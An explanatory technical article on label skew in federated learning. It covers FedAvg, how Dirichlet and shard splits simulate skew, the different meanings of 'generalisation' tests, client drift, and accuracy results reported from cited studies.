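# Label skew in federated learning and how well the global model generalises to unseen data sources

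## Federated learning, label skew and unseen data sources

Federated learning lets many parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. The parties, or clients, may be phones, hospitals, shops or wildlife cameras. A central server sends a model to the clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back only the updated model. The server then merges the updated models into a single global model.

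McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "federated learning", and the algorithm that most later work starts from, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind. What people type and photograph on their phones is good training data for keyboard and photo apps, but much of it is too private to copy to a data centre. Keeping the data on the phone does not guarantee that they stay secret, however. If a model's inputs are word counts, the non-zero entries in a phone's update reveal which words its user typed.

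Federated learning also has a statistical drawback, because the data can't be shuffled across clients. When all the data is in one place, a developer can shuffle it so that every batch roughly resembles the whole. In a federation, each client trains on whatever data its own users, patients or surroundings produce, and the server has to combine the results into one model.

### One round of federated averaging

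McMahan and colleagues' algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), repeats a cycle called a round many times. For example, three hospitals might want a model that sorts scans into three diagnoses. Hospital A holds 600 labelled scans, hospital B 300 and hospital C 100. The model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and θ denotes the current list. One round runs as follows.

1. The server chooses the clients for this round, often a random fraction of them, and sends each one θ.
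2. Each client trains on its own data. It takes a small batch of scans, computes the gradient (the direction in which a small change of the parameters alters the error fastest), moves the parameters a short step against it, and repeats. With five passes over the data and batches of 50, hospital A takes 60 steps, B takes 30 and C takes 10.
3. The clients send back their changed models, θ_A, θ_B and θ_C.
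4. The server averages these models, parameter by parameter, and gives each client a weight in proportion to its number of examples.

With n_i for the number of examples at client i and n for the total over the clients in the round, the average is

θ_new = w_A θ_A + w_B θ_B + w_C θ_C, where w_i = n_i / n.

The aggregation weights here are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Whether averaging the parameters of neural networks works can depend on the parameters they started from. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 images. The averaged model was bad when the two started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it did much better on the full training set than either original model. FedAvg relies on this effect, since all clients begin each round from the same θ.

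Clients take many local steps to reduce communication. Phones have slow uplinks and join only while charging on free wi-fi, but they can easily do more computation. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary training took 99,000 steps to reach 85% accuracy, and each step would have required a round of communication. FedAvg reached the same accuracy in 2,000 rounds, though the clients in that experiment held evenly shuffled data.

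### Label skew, domain skew and label shift

Real clients do not hold shuffled data. Suppose that the three hospitals see the three diagnoses in these proportions:

| Client | Examples | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | FedAvg weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 300 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 100 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Weighted mix | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.23 | |

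The clients differ in how often each label occurs, which is label skew. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021) gives the medical example of countries in the Southern Hemisphere, which may have more skin cancer patients because of the ozone hole. The bottom row shows the label mix that the FedAvg weights imply. For label 1 it is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50, and the other two are calculated the same way. Pooling all 1,000 scans would give the same mix, because weighting each client by its number of examples counts every scan equally.

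Domain skew occurs when clients' data come from different domains. A domain is a source with its own style of input, such as one make of scanner, or sketches as opposed to photos. Wildlife cameras usually have both label skew and domain skew. One camera by a river records mostly deer and another in the hills mostly foxes, which is label skew. Each camera also has its own background, angle and light, which is domain skew.

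Label shift is a stricter notion, in which label frequencies differ between two datasets but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. In *Overcoming label shift with target-aware federated learning*, Listo Zec, Breitholtz and Johansson (2025) give the example of a new shop that sells more of some product categories than the shops that trained the model, while the customers who buy any given category are alike everywhere. The assumption is convenient but may well be false. Listo Zec and colleagues concede that it may not hold for their own wildlife photographs, since the cameras are in different places.

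One cannot distinguish label skew from domain skew by looking at the inputs alone. In *FLUX*, Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) sort differences between clients into four overlapping kinds, according to whether the inputs, the labels, the labels given the inputs, or the inputs given the labels vary. If hospital A sees far more of diagnosis 1 than hospital B, its scans as a whole will look different from B's even if both hospitals own the same scanner. To separate domain skew from label skew, one has to compare the two hospitals' scans of the same diagnosis.

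### Four tests that share a name

Papers on federated learning do not all run the same test when they report "generalisation" or "out-of-distribution" performance. Part of the confusion is that the data can differ in two ways, among the clients and between training and test. Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithms for Federated Domain Generalization*, point out that these differences are independent of each other. For example, three hospitals may have very different patients while the test uses more scans from the same three, or the hospitals may be nearly identical while the test uses scans from a new machine.

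| Test | Test data, for hospitals A, B and C | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled test set | Fresh scans from A, B and C, in the mix (0.50, 0.27, 0.23) | The individual scans |
| Target with a new label mix | Scans of the same kind in another mix, say (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | How often each diagnosis occurs |
| Non-participating client | Scans from hospital D, which comes from the same population of hospitals but never trains | The client |
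| Held-out domain | Scans from a make of scanner that A, B and C do not own | The style of the input |

The target is whatever data the finished model will meet in use. Much of the literature assumes, without saying so, that this is the clients' pooled data. In the founding paper, McMahan and colleagues used two kinds of test and reported both results as test accuracy. For a model of Shakespeare's text, they made each speaking role a client, trained on the first 80% of its lines and tested on the rest, so the model was tested on the same clients it was trained on. For a model that predicts the next word in social-media posts, they tested on posts by authors who had taken no part in training.

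A model that scores well on a pooled test set can score worse on a new data source with a different label mix. Under label shift, its accuracy on the new source is its accuracy on each label, weighted by how common that label is there. For example, a hypothetical model that gets 95% of label 1 right, 90% of label 2 and 60% of label 3 might score 86% on the pooled test set. At a hospital where 20% of cases are label 1, 20% are label 2 and 60% are label 3, it would score 73%, because the label it handles worst is now the most common.

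A different mix of diagnoses can also hurt a model that fits the pooled data perfectly. For example, if diagnoses 1 and 3 produce a certain blurred scan equally often and diagnosis 2 never does, the better guess is whichever of 1 and 3 is more common. That is diagnosis 1 in the pooled data, where their shares are 0.50 and 0.23, but diagnosis 3 at the new hospital, where their shares are 0.2 and 0.6. This problem would not arise if every scan pointed to exactly one diagnosis, though the uneven accuracy would remain.

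Listo Zec and colleagues measured how much accuracy can be lost. They gave each simulated client only three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested on a target client with its own three. FedAvg reached 44.0% accuracy, while an oracle version trained on clients with exactly the target's label mix reached 85.5%. Only part of this gap comes from FedAvg's weights, because the oracle's clients held only the target's classes, so it had to distinguish three classes while FedAvg had to distinguish ten.

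Testing on non-participating clients measures how well the global model generalises to new clients from the same population as the training clients. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, treat clients as random draws from a large population, each with its own data distribution. They hold out some clients entirely, for example a fifth, and also some of the data of every client that trains. The out-of-sample gap is the drop in performance from training examples to unseen examples from the same clients. The participation gap is the further drop from those clients to clients that never trained. A study must hold out both clients and data to measure the two gaps separately.

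On the hundred-class CIFAR-100 dataset, Yuan and colleagues' federated model scored 99.8% on training data, 57.2% on fresh data from participating clients and 54.2% on clients that never trained. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy from the training data is ordinary overfitting. The participation gap, which is the difference between the last two figures, ranged from 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points across their six tasks. These are averages, and accuracy on the non-participating clients had a longer tail at the low end, so some of them did much worse. The gap would be exactly zero if all clients had the same data distribution, so Yuan and colleagues propose it as a measure of how diverse a federation is.

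*Advocating for the Silent* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between all possible clients, the smaller set that ever trains, and the still smaller set that the server selects in a given round. A hospital that misses one round but trains in another is a participating client. Only clients that never train are non-participating and belong in this test.

When the test domain is held out of training, we can no longer assume that the training and test data come from a common population. *FedUDG* (2026) states the aim as learning from several source domains and generalising to an unseen target domain. Yuan and colleagues explain how this differs from their own test. As more clients join from one population, the training data come to resemble the data in use, but not data from a domain that training never includes. For example, recruiting a hundred more hospitals that use an old scanner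 adds no scans from a new one.

Studies of hospitals tend to fall between these two tests. Ma, Li and Peng (2024), in *Beyond the Federation*, predicted patient mortality from the records of about 19,000 patients at 72 American hospitals. A model with high accuracy inside the federation failed badly on hospitals outside it. The paper calls these hospitals "out-of-federation", a term that would fit any client that took no part in training. But the evaluation grouped patients by census region, and a hospital in another region is closer to a new domain than to another draw from the same pool. Similarly, in a digit-recognition experiment with 20 clients in *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts* (2026), FedAvg's accuracy fell steadily as a growing share of test clients had data distributions that were absent from training.

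A held-out domain is not always a hard test. Bai and colleagues compare the score of a model trained without the test domain with the score of one whose training data included part of it. For FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the ratio of the two scores was 1, so the held-out domains contained nothing new. A high score on FEMNIST is therefore no evidence that a model will work well on images from a new scanner. A low score on a truly different domain is also hard to interpret, because a new hospital often has both a new scanner and a new mix of patients, and their effects cannot be separated using a single accuracy figure.

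### Where label skew can enter

Most studies of label skew simulate it by dividing a fixed dataset among simulated clients using the Dirichlet distribution, which randomly splits a whole into shares. A smaller value of its parameter α makes the shares more uneven and the skew stronger. *Benchmarking Data Heterogeneity Evaluation Approaches for Personalized Federated Learning* (2024) describes a procedure that draws one set of shares for each label and divides that label's examples accordingly. The split among the three hospitals could have arisen this way, with A receiving 96% of the 500 scans with label 1, B none and C 4%.

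The shares for each label sum to one, so every scan goes to exactly one client. The pooled data are therefore the same 1,000 scans for every value of α, and a model trained on them would not depend on α. Bai and colleagues warn that a recipe that draws a label mix for each client instead does not guarantee this, since some examples may go to two clients and others to none.

FedAvg shares this indifference in one special case, as McMahan and colleagues showed. Let every client take part, and let each take a single step using all of its data. Client i computes g_i, the average gradient over its n_i examples, and moves to θ_i = θ − η g_i, where η is the step size. The server's average is then

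Suppose each client i starts from the global model θ and takes one gradient step with learning rate η on all n_i of its examples, giving θ_i = θ − η g_i, where g_i is the client's mean gradient. If the server weights each client by its share of the n examples, w_i = n_i/n, the averaged model is Σ w_i θ_i = θ − η Σ w_i g_i = θ − η × (1/n) × (the sum of the gradients of all n examples). This is the same as one gradient step on the pooled data, however the examples are divided among clients.

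The last expression is one step of centralised training on the pooled data, and it does not depend on which client held which example. Lucchetti and Völp (2026) stress in *CovFedAvg* that this holds for any client distributions, so differences between clients do not by themselves make FedAvg perform badly. The one technical condition is that each example's gradient must not depend on the other examples in its batch. Batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a network's internal signals using batch averages, violates this condition.

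When the pooled data are fixed, label skew can do harm only where this special case breaks down. The most familiar cause is extra local steps. After the first step, hospital A computes its next gradient at θ_A and B at θ_B, so the sum is no longer the gradient of the pooled data at any one point. The local models move towards their own optima, which researchers call client drift. *Federated Learning with Uncertainty Quantification on Pseudo Label Exchange* (2026) cites a proof by Karimireddy and colleagues that drift persists even when all clients take part and use all their data at each step. This is consistent with the equivalence, which covers only one local step.

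The digit experiments of McMahan and colleagues fit this account. They compared shuffled data with a split in which most clients held only two digits, and counted the rounds a network needed to reach 99% accuracy on the pooled test set. With one full-data step per round, skew did no harm: the network took 626 rounds on the shuffled data and 483 on the skewed data. Five such steps per round cut the shuffled count to 179 but raised the skewed count to 1,000. Taking 300 smaller steps per round reduced both counts, to 20 on the shuffled data and 229 on the skewed data. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because only a tenth of the clients took part in each round.

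Absent clients can also change the label mix. If hospital B misses a round, the weights become 600/700 for A and 100/700 for C, and the implied mix shifts from (0.50, 0.27, 0.23) to about (0.71, 0.17, 0.11), which roughly halves label 3's share. When the server picks among equally large clients at random, such errors cancel on average over many rounds. Real absences are less random. McMahan and colleagues note that phones of American and British English speakers will probably be plugged in at different times, so one dialect may be missing at a given hour.

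The remaining option is to change the weights FedAvg gives each hospital. When every hospital takes part and runs a single local step, FedAvg follows the pooled label mix exactly, which is the wrong mix for a target at (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Listo Zec and colleagues prove that if some set of weights reproduces the target's label mix, and label shift holds, then a single step with those weights is on average the step one would take with data from the target. The proof does not extend to several local steps, and no weighting of A, B and C can supply scans from a machine that none of them owns.

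## How Dirichlet splits simulate label skew

Researchers simulate label skew partly because real federated datasets are scarce, as the rules that keep data on the clients also keep them out of benchmarks. Li and colleagues point out that splitting a public dataset also lets the experimenter set and measure the strength of the skew and change the number of clients, whereas a real federation has one fixed setting. They concede that an artificial split may miss much of the complexity of real data.

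### Drawing the clients' labels at random

One way to make a Dirichlet draw for ten labels is to draw ten independent positive numbers from a gamma distribution with shape α and mean α, then divide each by their total. When α is small, most of the numbers are almost zero, so one or two labels make up nearly all of the total.

Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew a label mix for each client. Their method has three steps.

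1. Fix the number of examples per client.
2. For each client, draw its label shares from the Dirichlet distribution.
3. Fill the client with examples in those proportions.

In one such split, 100 clients each hold 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. A label can run out before every client is full. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) handles this by giving each image to only one client and, once a label is exhausted, rescaling the remaining clients' shares over the labels that are left. The last clients therefore get whatever images remain, regardless of the label mix they drew.

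The label-wise recipe, which draws the clients' shares of each label, is the one that could have produced the split among the three hospitals. It appeared in *Bayesian Nonparametric Federated Learning of Neural Networks* (2019) with α = 0.5. The recipe doesn't fix the total number of examples per client, so client sizes also become unequal. With N clients and K equally common labels, the standard deviation of client size, as a fraction of the average size, is √((N − 1) / (K(Nα + 1))). For 100 clients and ten labels, this is 44% at α = 0.5 and 95% at α = 0.1. Lowering α therefore makes both the label mixes and the client sizes more uneven, and FedAvg weights clients by size. *Benchmarking Data Heterogeneity Evaluation Approaches for Personalized Federated Learning* describes a split for studying unequal sizes separately, in which a single Dirichlet draw sets each client's share of the whole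 dataset and every client has the same label mix.

*Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) combines these methods. It draws a label mix for each client, then rescales the clients' shares of each label so that they add up to the number of examples available. This uses all the data, but the clients' datasets again differ in size.

Hussaini, Theiß and Stein (2025), in *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, also keep client sizes equal. They start with a matrix with one row per client and one column per label, and draw each row from a Dirichlet distribution. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm scales the rows to their required totals, then the columns to theirs, and repeats until both hold. Each entry in the final matrix is the fraction of a label's examples that a client receives, so each column must sum to 1. With K equally common labels and N clients of equal size, each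 row must sum to K/N. The paper prints this ratio as N/K, which is correct only if N = K. Of all matrices with these totals, the algorithm finds the one closest to the original draw in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

For example, two clients split a dataset that has 100 examples of each of two labels. Client A draws label shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and client B draws 0.6 and 0.4. Giving each client 100 examples would take 150 examples of label 1, but only 100 exist.

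| Method | A: label 1, label 2 | B: label 1, label 2 | Client sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client-wise, A filled first | 90, 10 | 10, 90 | 100, 100 |
| Rescaling within each label | 60, 20 | 40, 80 | 80, 120 |
| Sinkhorn balancing | 71, 29 | 29, 71 | 100, 100 |

Client B drew a mix that leaned towards label 1 but received mostly label 2 under all three methods. Although the effect is weaker with many clients, whose demands tend to balance out, it is a good reason to publish the label counts the clients actually received along with α.

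### Two labels per client

McMahan and colleagues used an older scheme, without a Dirichlet draw, for their skewed digit experiment. They sorted the dataset by label, cut it into equal blocks called shards, and gave each client two. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) generalises this to s shards per client, so that each client has at most s labels and all clients have the same amount of data. Its experiments still use shards, alongside the label-wise Dirichlet recipe.

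A variant assigns two labels to each client at random and divides each label's examples equally among the clients that hold it. Client sizes then depend on how many clients share a label. With few clients, some labels may go unassigned. If ten clients each get two of ten labels, the chance that no client gets a given label is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so on average about one label is missing from training unless the code prevents it. Any two of these clients have a 62% chance of sharing no labels.

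Hsu and colleagues considered sort-and-divide splits with only ten clients somewhat unrealistic, because real federations usually have more clients and more complicated label mixes. The Dirichlet distribution also lets an experimenter vary the skew continuously.

### How much skew a given α produces

If each of K labels has the same parameter α, a label's share at a client averages 1/K, and its variance is

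Var(q) = (1/K)(1 − 1/K) / (Kα + 1).

Entropy is easier to interpret. The entropy of a label mix, −Σ q ln q, is 0 when a client holds one label and ln K when it holds all K equally. Its expected value under the Dirichlet distribution is

E[H] = ψ(Kα + 1) − ψ(α + 1),

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Taking the exponential turns this into an effective number of labels: a client with an effective number of 3 has the same entropy as one that holds three labels equally. For K = 10 the values are as follows.

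| α per label | Standard deviation of a share (mean 0.1) | Effective number of labels | α if the paper writes Dir(αp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 5.3 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 9.6 | 100 |

At α = 0.1, the average client holds about as few labels as in the two-label scheme, but some clients hold hardly more than one label while others hold four or five. The formulas are exact for the client-wise draw, before any correction for labels that run out. They also hold closely for the label-wise recipe when there are many clients and the labels are equally common, because one client's portions of the ten labels then behave like ten gamma draws.

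### Why α is not comparable across papers

The last column of the table matters because papers use two notations for α. Hsu and colleagues write Dir(αp), where p is the list of overall label shares. With ten equally common labels, each entry of p is 0.1, so their α = 0.1 means 0.01 per label. *Fed-BAC* (2026), like most users of the label-wise recipe, applies α to each entry separately, so α = 0.1 means 0.1 per label. The same α can therefore give a typical client 1.1 effective labels or 2.3. In the Dir(αp) notation, the α that matches a given per-label value also grows with the number of labels. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* tries values up to 100 on CIFAR-10 and up to 1,000 on CIFAR-100, and both limits equal 10 per label.

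Even with a per-label α, the skew depends on the number of labels. *Decoupling General and Personalized Knowledge in Federated Learning* (2024) plots the data of 20 clients and concludes that, at the same α, clients differ more on a dataset with 50 labels than on one with ten. The entropy formula also gives more skew with more labels if skew is measured by the proportion of labels a client covers. At α = 0.1, a client effectively holds 23% of the labels when there are ten but only 17% when there are fifty.

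Another mistake is to read α = 1 as "no skew", when a perfectly even split corresponds to infinite α. If α is 1 for every label, all label mixes are equally likely, including very lopsided ones. The effective number of labels is 6.9, whereas dealing out 500 examples per client at random would give about 9.9. *Private Federated Multiclass Post-Hoc Calibration* (Maddock, Cormode and Maple, 2025) uses the label-wise recipe and equates α = 1 with IID sampling, meaning that every client draws from the same distribution. If its runs at α = 1 followed the recipe, the supposedly even baseline already contained label skew.

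*Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021), a survey, even has the direction backwards, stating that a larger parameter makes the split more unbalanced.

Because the split is drawn at random, two runs with the same α can give the clients quite different data, especially when α is small and there are few clients. A comparison based on one split may therefore partly reflect luck. Hsu and colleagues averaged each result over five random client populations for each α.

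### Labels that are rare everywhere

When all of the data is used, these recipes leave the pooled label mix as it was, and CIFAR-10 has the same number of images for every label. In real data some labels are rare at every client. Lin and Wang (2026), in *FedLTLib*, describe the two problems with separate numbers. The imbalance factor, IF, is the number of examples of the commonest label divided by that of the rarest, counted over all clients together. The Dirichlet α then governs how the clients share each label. Between the two extremes the counts shrink by a constant ratio ρ:

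N_k = N_0 ρ^k, with ρ = IF^(−1/(K−1)).

For CIFAR-10 with IF = 100, ρ is 0.60 and class sizes range from 5,000 images down to 50. Most studies of label skew use IF = 1 and a small α. A large IF with a very large α gives every client the same imbalanced mix of labels, so each client has the same long-tail problem as in centralised training. Lin and Wang regard a large IF with a small α as the hardest and most realistic case.

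The two effects compound. If 20 clients split this version of CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5 and round their portions down to whole images, about 5% of them will have no images of the most common label, and about 46% will have none of the rarest. With α fixed at 0.5, Lin and Wang found that FedAvg's accuracy fell from 84.5% at IF = 10 to 64.3% at IF = 100, so reporting α alone would not distinguish the two runs. Some of the drop in accuracy is due to the smaller training set, which shrinks from about 20,400 images to 12,400. The test set is also balanced, so its label mix differs from that of the training data.

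A poor result on a label may be due to a shortage of examples across the whole federation rather than to label skew, so the total count is worth checking first. Lin and Wang observe that researchers developing methods for rare labels also disagree on this setting, with some assuming a balanced pool and others a long-tailed one.

### Splits that also change the inputs

Under any of these label-based recipes, a client's cat photos are a random sample of the dataset's cat photos, so the label-shift assumption holds by construction. Real clients may hold different kinds of cat photos.

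Siomos, Ngo and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Federated Dataset Simulation* and propose splitting datasets by learned features instead. They define a split by a function that describes each example and a rule that assigns examples to clients based on those descriptions. In a label Dirichlet split, the description is the label. Their geometric split uses the internal features of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. They compress these features, group them with k-means, and give each client one cluster. In their semantic split, a vision-language model describes each image by chosen criteria, such as the main object or the lighting, and a language model sorts the descriptions into categories. Each client draws preferences over the categories from a Dirichlet distribution, and an image is more likely to go to a client whose preferences match it on every criterion.

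They measure the results by comparing clients in pairs. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two clients' label mixes differ, from 0 for identical mixes to ln 2 (about 0.69) for clients with no label in common. Maximum mean discrepancy measures how much their image features differ, using a different network from the one that made the split. These figures are for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 labels, with ten clients. FedAvg started from pretrained weights, and the accuracies are for a global validation set, so they do not measure performance on new clients or domains.

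| Split | Label divergence | Feature discrepancy (× 0.01) | FedAvg accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.005 | 0.00 | 74.6% |
| Label Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 0.572 | 0.55 | 71.6% |
| Semantic, α = 0.1 | 0.240 | 1.33 | 70.4% |
| Geometric | 0.655 | 9.70 | 64.8% |

The label Dirichlet split separates clients strongly by label but hardly at all by appearance. The geometric split lowers FedAvg's accuracy by about 10 points, three times as much as the Dirichlet split, but it also has the largest label divergence, so it does not isolate the effect of the inputs. The semantic split is better evidence of that effect, because with ten clients it lowers accuracy slightly more than the Dirichlet split despite having less than half the label divergence. With five or twenty clients, however, the Dirichlet split lowers accuracy more.

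Siomos and colleagues write the label split as Dir(αp), but their α is evidently per label. Taken literally, Dir(αp) with α = 0.1 and 200 labels would leave almost no overlap between clients and push the divergence close to 0.69. With many labels, a per-label α gives an expected divergence of about ln 2 − ψ(2α + 1) + ψ(α + 1), which is 0.56 at α = 0.1 and close to the measured value.

The type of split also affected which training method looked best. Siomos and colleagues compared seven methods, including FedAvg, on Tiny ImageNet with ten clients. From random starting weights, FedSAM came last under label skew and first under the geometric split. The rank correlation between the two orderings was −0.57 from random weights and 0.18 from pretrained weights. From random weights, six of the seven methods were within 1.5 points of each other under the geometric split, so the reversal there is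 weak evidence of how much the choice of method matters. From pretrained weights the gaps were larger, at 9 points even without the worst method.

Siomos and colleagues acknowledge that a harder split is not necessarily more realistic. They compared geometric splits with three datasets that come with natural clients. For FEMNIST, where each client is one writer, the natural label divergence was 0.130, and the geometric split raised it to 0.643. By the formula above, 0.130 corresponds to a per-label α of roughly 1.5 to 2, which is much milder skew than the α of 0.1 used in many experiments. The other two natural datasets had even lower label divergences, 0.115 for skin-lesion images and 0.010 for photos of everyday objects from four sources.

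Siomos and colleagues also note that all their experiments use images and that the semantic split depends on models that count objects poorly. The geometric clusters mostly follow what a picture shows, such as its main object or scene, and hardly follow its lighting, colour or camera. Siomos and colleagues have no evidence that the clusters separate images by device, sensor or compression, which would require features sensitive to those things. A new make of hospital scanner is a difference of this kind. Simulating it requires data with known domains, which Bai and colleagues divide among clients using a domain-mixing parameter λ.

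## How label skew harms the global model during training

The most familiar way label skew harms FedAvg is client drift, which builds up over several local steps. Under label skew, this drift is easiest to see in the network's last layer.

### What local training does to the scores

The last layer gives each label c a score, or logit, z_c = v_c · h(x) + b_c, where h(x) is the list of features that the earlier layers compute from the input x, v_c is the label's own list of weights, and b_c is a constant called the bias. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y for an example with true label y. Its derivative with respect to the true label's score is p_y − 1, and with respect to any other score z_c it is p_c, so each training step pushes the true label's score up and all the others down.

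If a client has no examples of a label, local training only pushes that label's score down. One gradient step of size η over the client's whole dataset changes the bias of label c by η(q_c − p̄_c), where q_c is the label's share of that dataset and p̄_c is the average probability the model gives it. Suppose the three hospitals train a model that ignores the scan and has only three biases, one per label, and that it starts by predicting the pooled label mix (0.50, 0.27, 0.23). One step with η = 1 changes the biases as follows.

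| Client | FedAvg weight | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | +0.30 | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.50 | +0.23 | +0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.30 | −0.27 | +0.57 |
| Weighted average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The individual changes are large, but they cancel exactly. If the hospitals keep training, each model's predictions approach its own hospital's label mix, and the probability of any absent label approaches zero. Suppose they stop when the probability of each absent label has fallen to 1%. Averaging the biases is then equivalent to taking a weighted geometric mean of the three sets of probabilities and rescaling it to sum to one, which gives about (0.43, 0.45, 0.12). Label 3 has lost half its share because hospital A, which has 60% of the weight, has no scans of it.

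Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) observed the same pattern in real networks in *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration*. They trained a CIFAR-10 model on five clients for 400 rounds, then compared its accuracy on each label with that of the clients' models after one more bout of local training. The clients' models did better than the global model on labels common in their own data and much worse on rare ones, and their accuracy on absent labels was almost zero. The features also got worse. In a plot of one client's features, images of a rare label and an absent label were mixed together, and only the common label was clearly separate.

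### Why the average settles in the wrong place

Client drift does not depend on labels or softmax, and can be shown with a single parameter θ. Client 1 has the loss ½θ², which is lowest at 0. Client 2 has the loss (3/2)(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1 and three times as steep. With equal weights, the pooled loss is lowest at 0.75, closer to client 2's optimum.

With learning rate 0.1, one local step takes client 1 a tenth of the way to its own optimum and client 2 three tenths of the way. After m steps they have covered fractions f₁ = 1 − 0.9^m and f₂ = 1 − 0.7^m of the distance. If the server averages the two models every round, the global model settles at f₂ / (f₁ + f₂).

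| Local steps per round | Client 1 covers | Client 2 covers | Global model settles at | Pooled loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| 5 | 41% | 83% | 0.67 | 0.194 |
| 10 | 65% | 97% | 0.60 | 0.210 |
| Very many | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.250 |

With one local step per round, client 2 moves three times as far as client 1 for the same distance from its optimum, so the average reflects client 2's steeper loss. With many steps, both clients reach their own optima, and the average is the midpoint between them. Extra rounds don't help, because with ten steps per round the clients move from 0.60 to 0.21 and 0.99 every time, and averaging returns the model to 0.60.

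This bias requires the clients' losses to differ in steepness as well as in their optima. If both losses were equally steep, the average would settle at the pooled optimum for any number of steps. Equal steepness would be a coincidence under label skew, because the loss at a client with mostly label 1 curves differently from the loss at a client with mostly label 3.

Taking several local steps per round is still useful because it speeds up early training. Starting from θ = 0, the model reaches 0.58 in two rounds with ten steps per round, but takes seven rounds with one. A smaller learning rate reduces the bias but loses some of this speed. With a learning rate of 0.01 and ten steps per round, the model settles at 0.73.

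A related bias arises when clients take different numbers of local steps. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, show that plain averaging then converges to a stationary point of a different objective from the one intended. Label-wise Dirichlet splits tend to cause this problem, because they make client sizes unequal and a client with more data takes more steps per pass. Hospitals A, B and C take 60, 30 and 10 steps, and FedAvg also weights their models 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. While the steps are small, size therefore counts twice, and the effective weights are about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The label mix that the global model fits moves from (0.50, 0.27, 0.23) towards (0.63, 0.25, 0.12). To correct the bias, Wang and colleagues propose FedNova, which normalises each client's update by its amount of local work before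 averaging.

### How much accuracy is lost

Hussaini and colleagues measured accuracy at several points within a round, which separates the damage done by local training from the damage that remains after averaging. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients for 100 rounds. In each round, every client trained for five epochs (passes over its own data). The table compares three ways of dividing the data, with results averaged over three repetitions. The second and third columns of figures show the accuracy of the clients' models after they have trained the global model further.

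| Split | Global model, pooled test set | After local training, pooled test set | After local training, client's own test data | Clients that train alone, pooled test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even labels | 64.8% | 59.1% | 58.8% | 36.2% |
| Dirichlet | 62.3% | 49.6% | 64.9% | 31.3% |
| Two labels per client | 31.1% | 17.5% | 88.0% | 17.0% |

The Dirichlet split lowers the global model's accuracy by only 2.5 points, while limiting each client to two labels lowers it by more than half. Hussaini and colleagues plot example splits with α = 1 but do not state the α used for the Dirichlet results. If it was also 1, a client would hold about seven effective labels out of ten, and a small drop in accuracy would be unsurprising.

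Further local training cuts pooled accuracy from 62.3% to 49.6% under the Dirichlet split. Label skew accounts for roughly seven points of this drop. The same training lowers accuracy by 5.8 points when every client has an even mix of labels, because clients with only about 500 images each also overfit. However, the extra training raises clients' accuracy on their own test data by 2.6 points.

When each client has only two labels, local training leaves its model almost unable to classify the other eight. A model that classified 88.0% of examples from its own two labels correctly and got everything else wrong would score 17.6% on ten equally common labels, and the client models score 17.5% on average. Averaging them recovers a good deal of accuracy, as the resulting global model scores 31.1%. Under the Dirichlet split, averaging recovers nearly all the accuracy lost in each round of local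 training.

Hussaini and colleagues call accuracy on the pooled test set "out-of-distribution generalisation". The term suits their interest in personalised models, since the pooled label mix is new to any single client. But the global model's training data has the same label mix as the pooled test set, so none of these figures measures performance on a new client or domain.

The harm also depends on the task. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the same three splits gave 98.7%, 98.4% and 85.8%, so the Dirichlet split did almost no harm.

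Hussaini and colleagues tested a variant in which each client starts a round from a blend of the global model and its own previous model. When the client's own model made up 75% of the blend, the global model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 31.1% to 45.6% under extreme skew, with two labels per client, but fell from 62.3% to 52.1% under the milder skew of the Dirichlet split.

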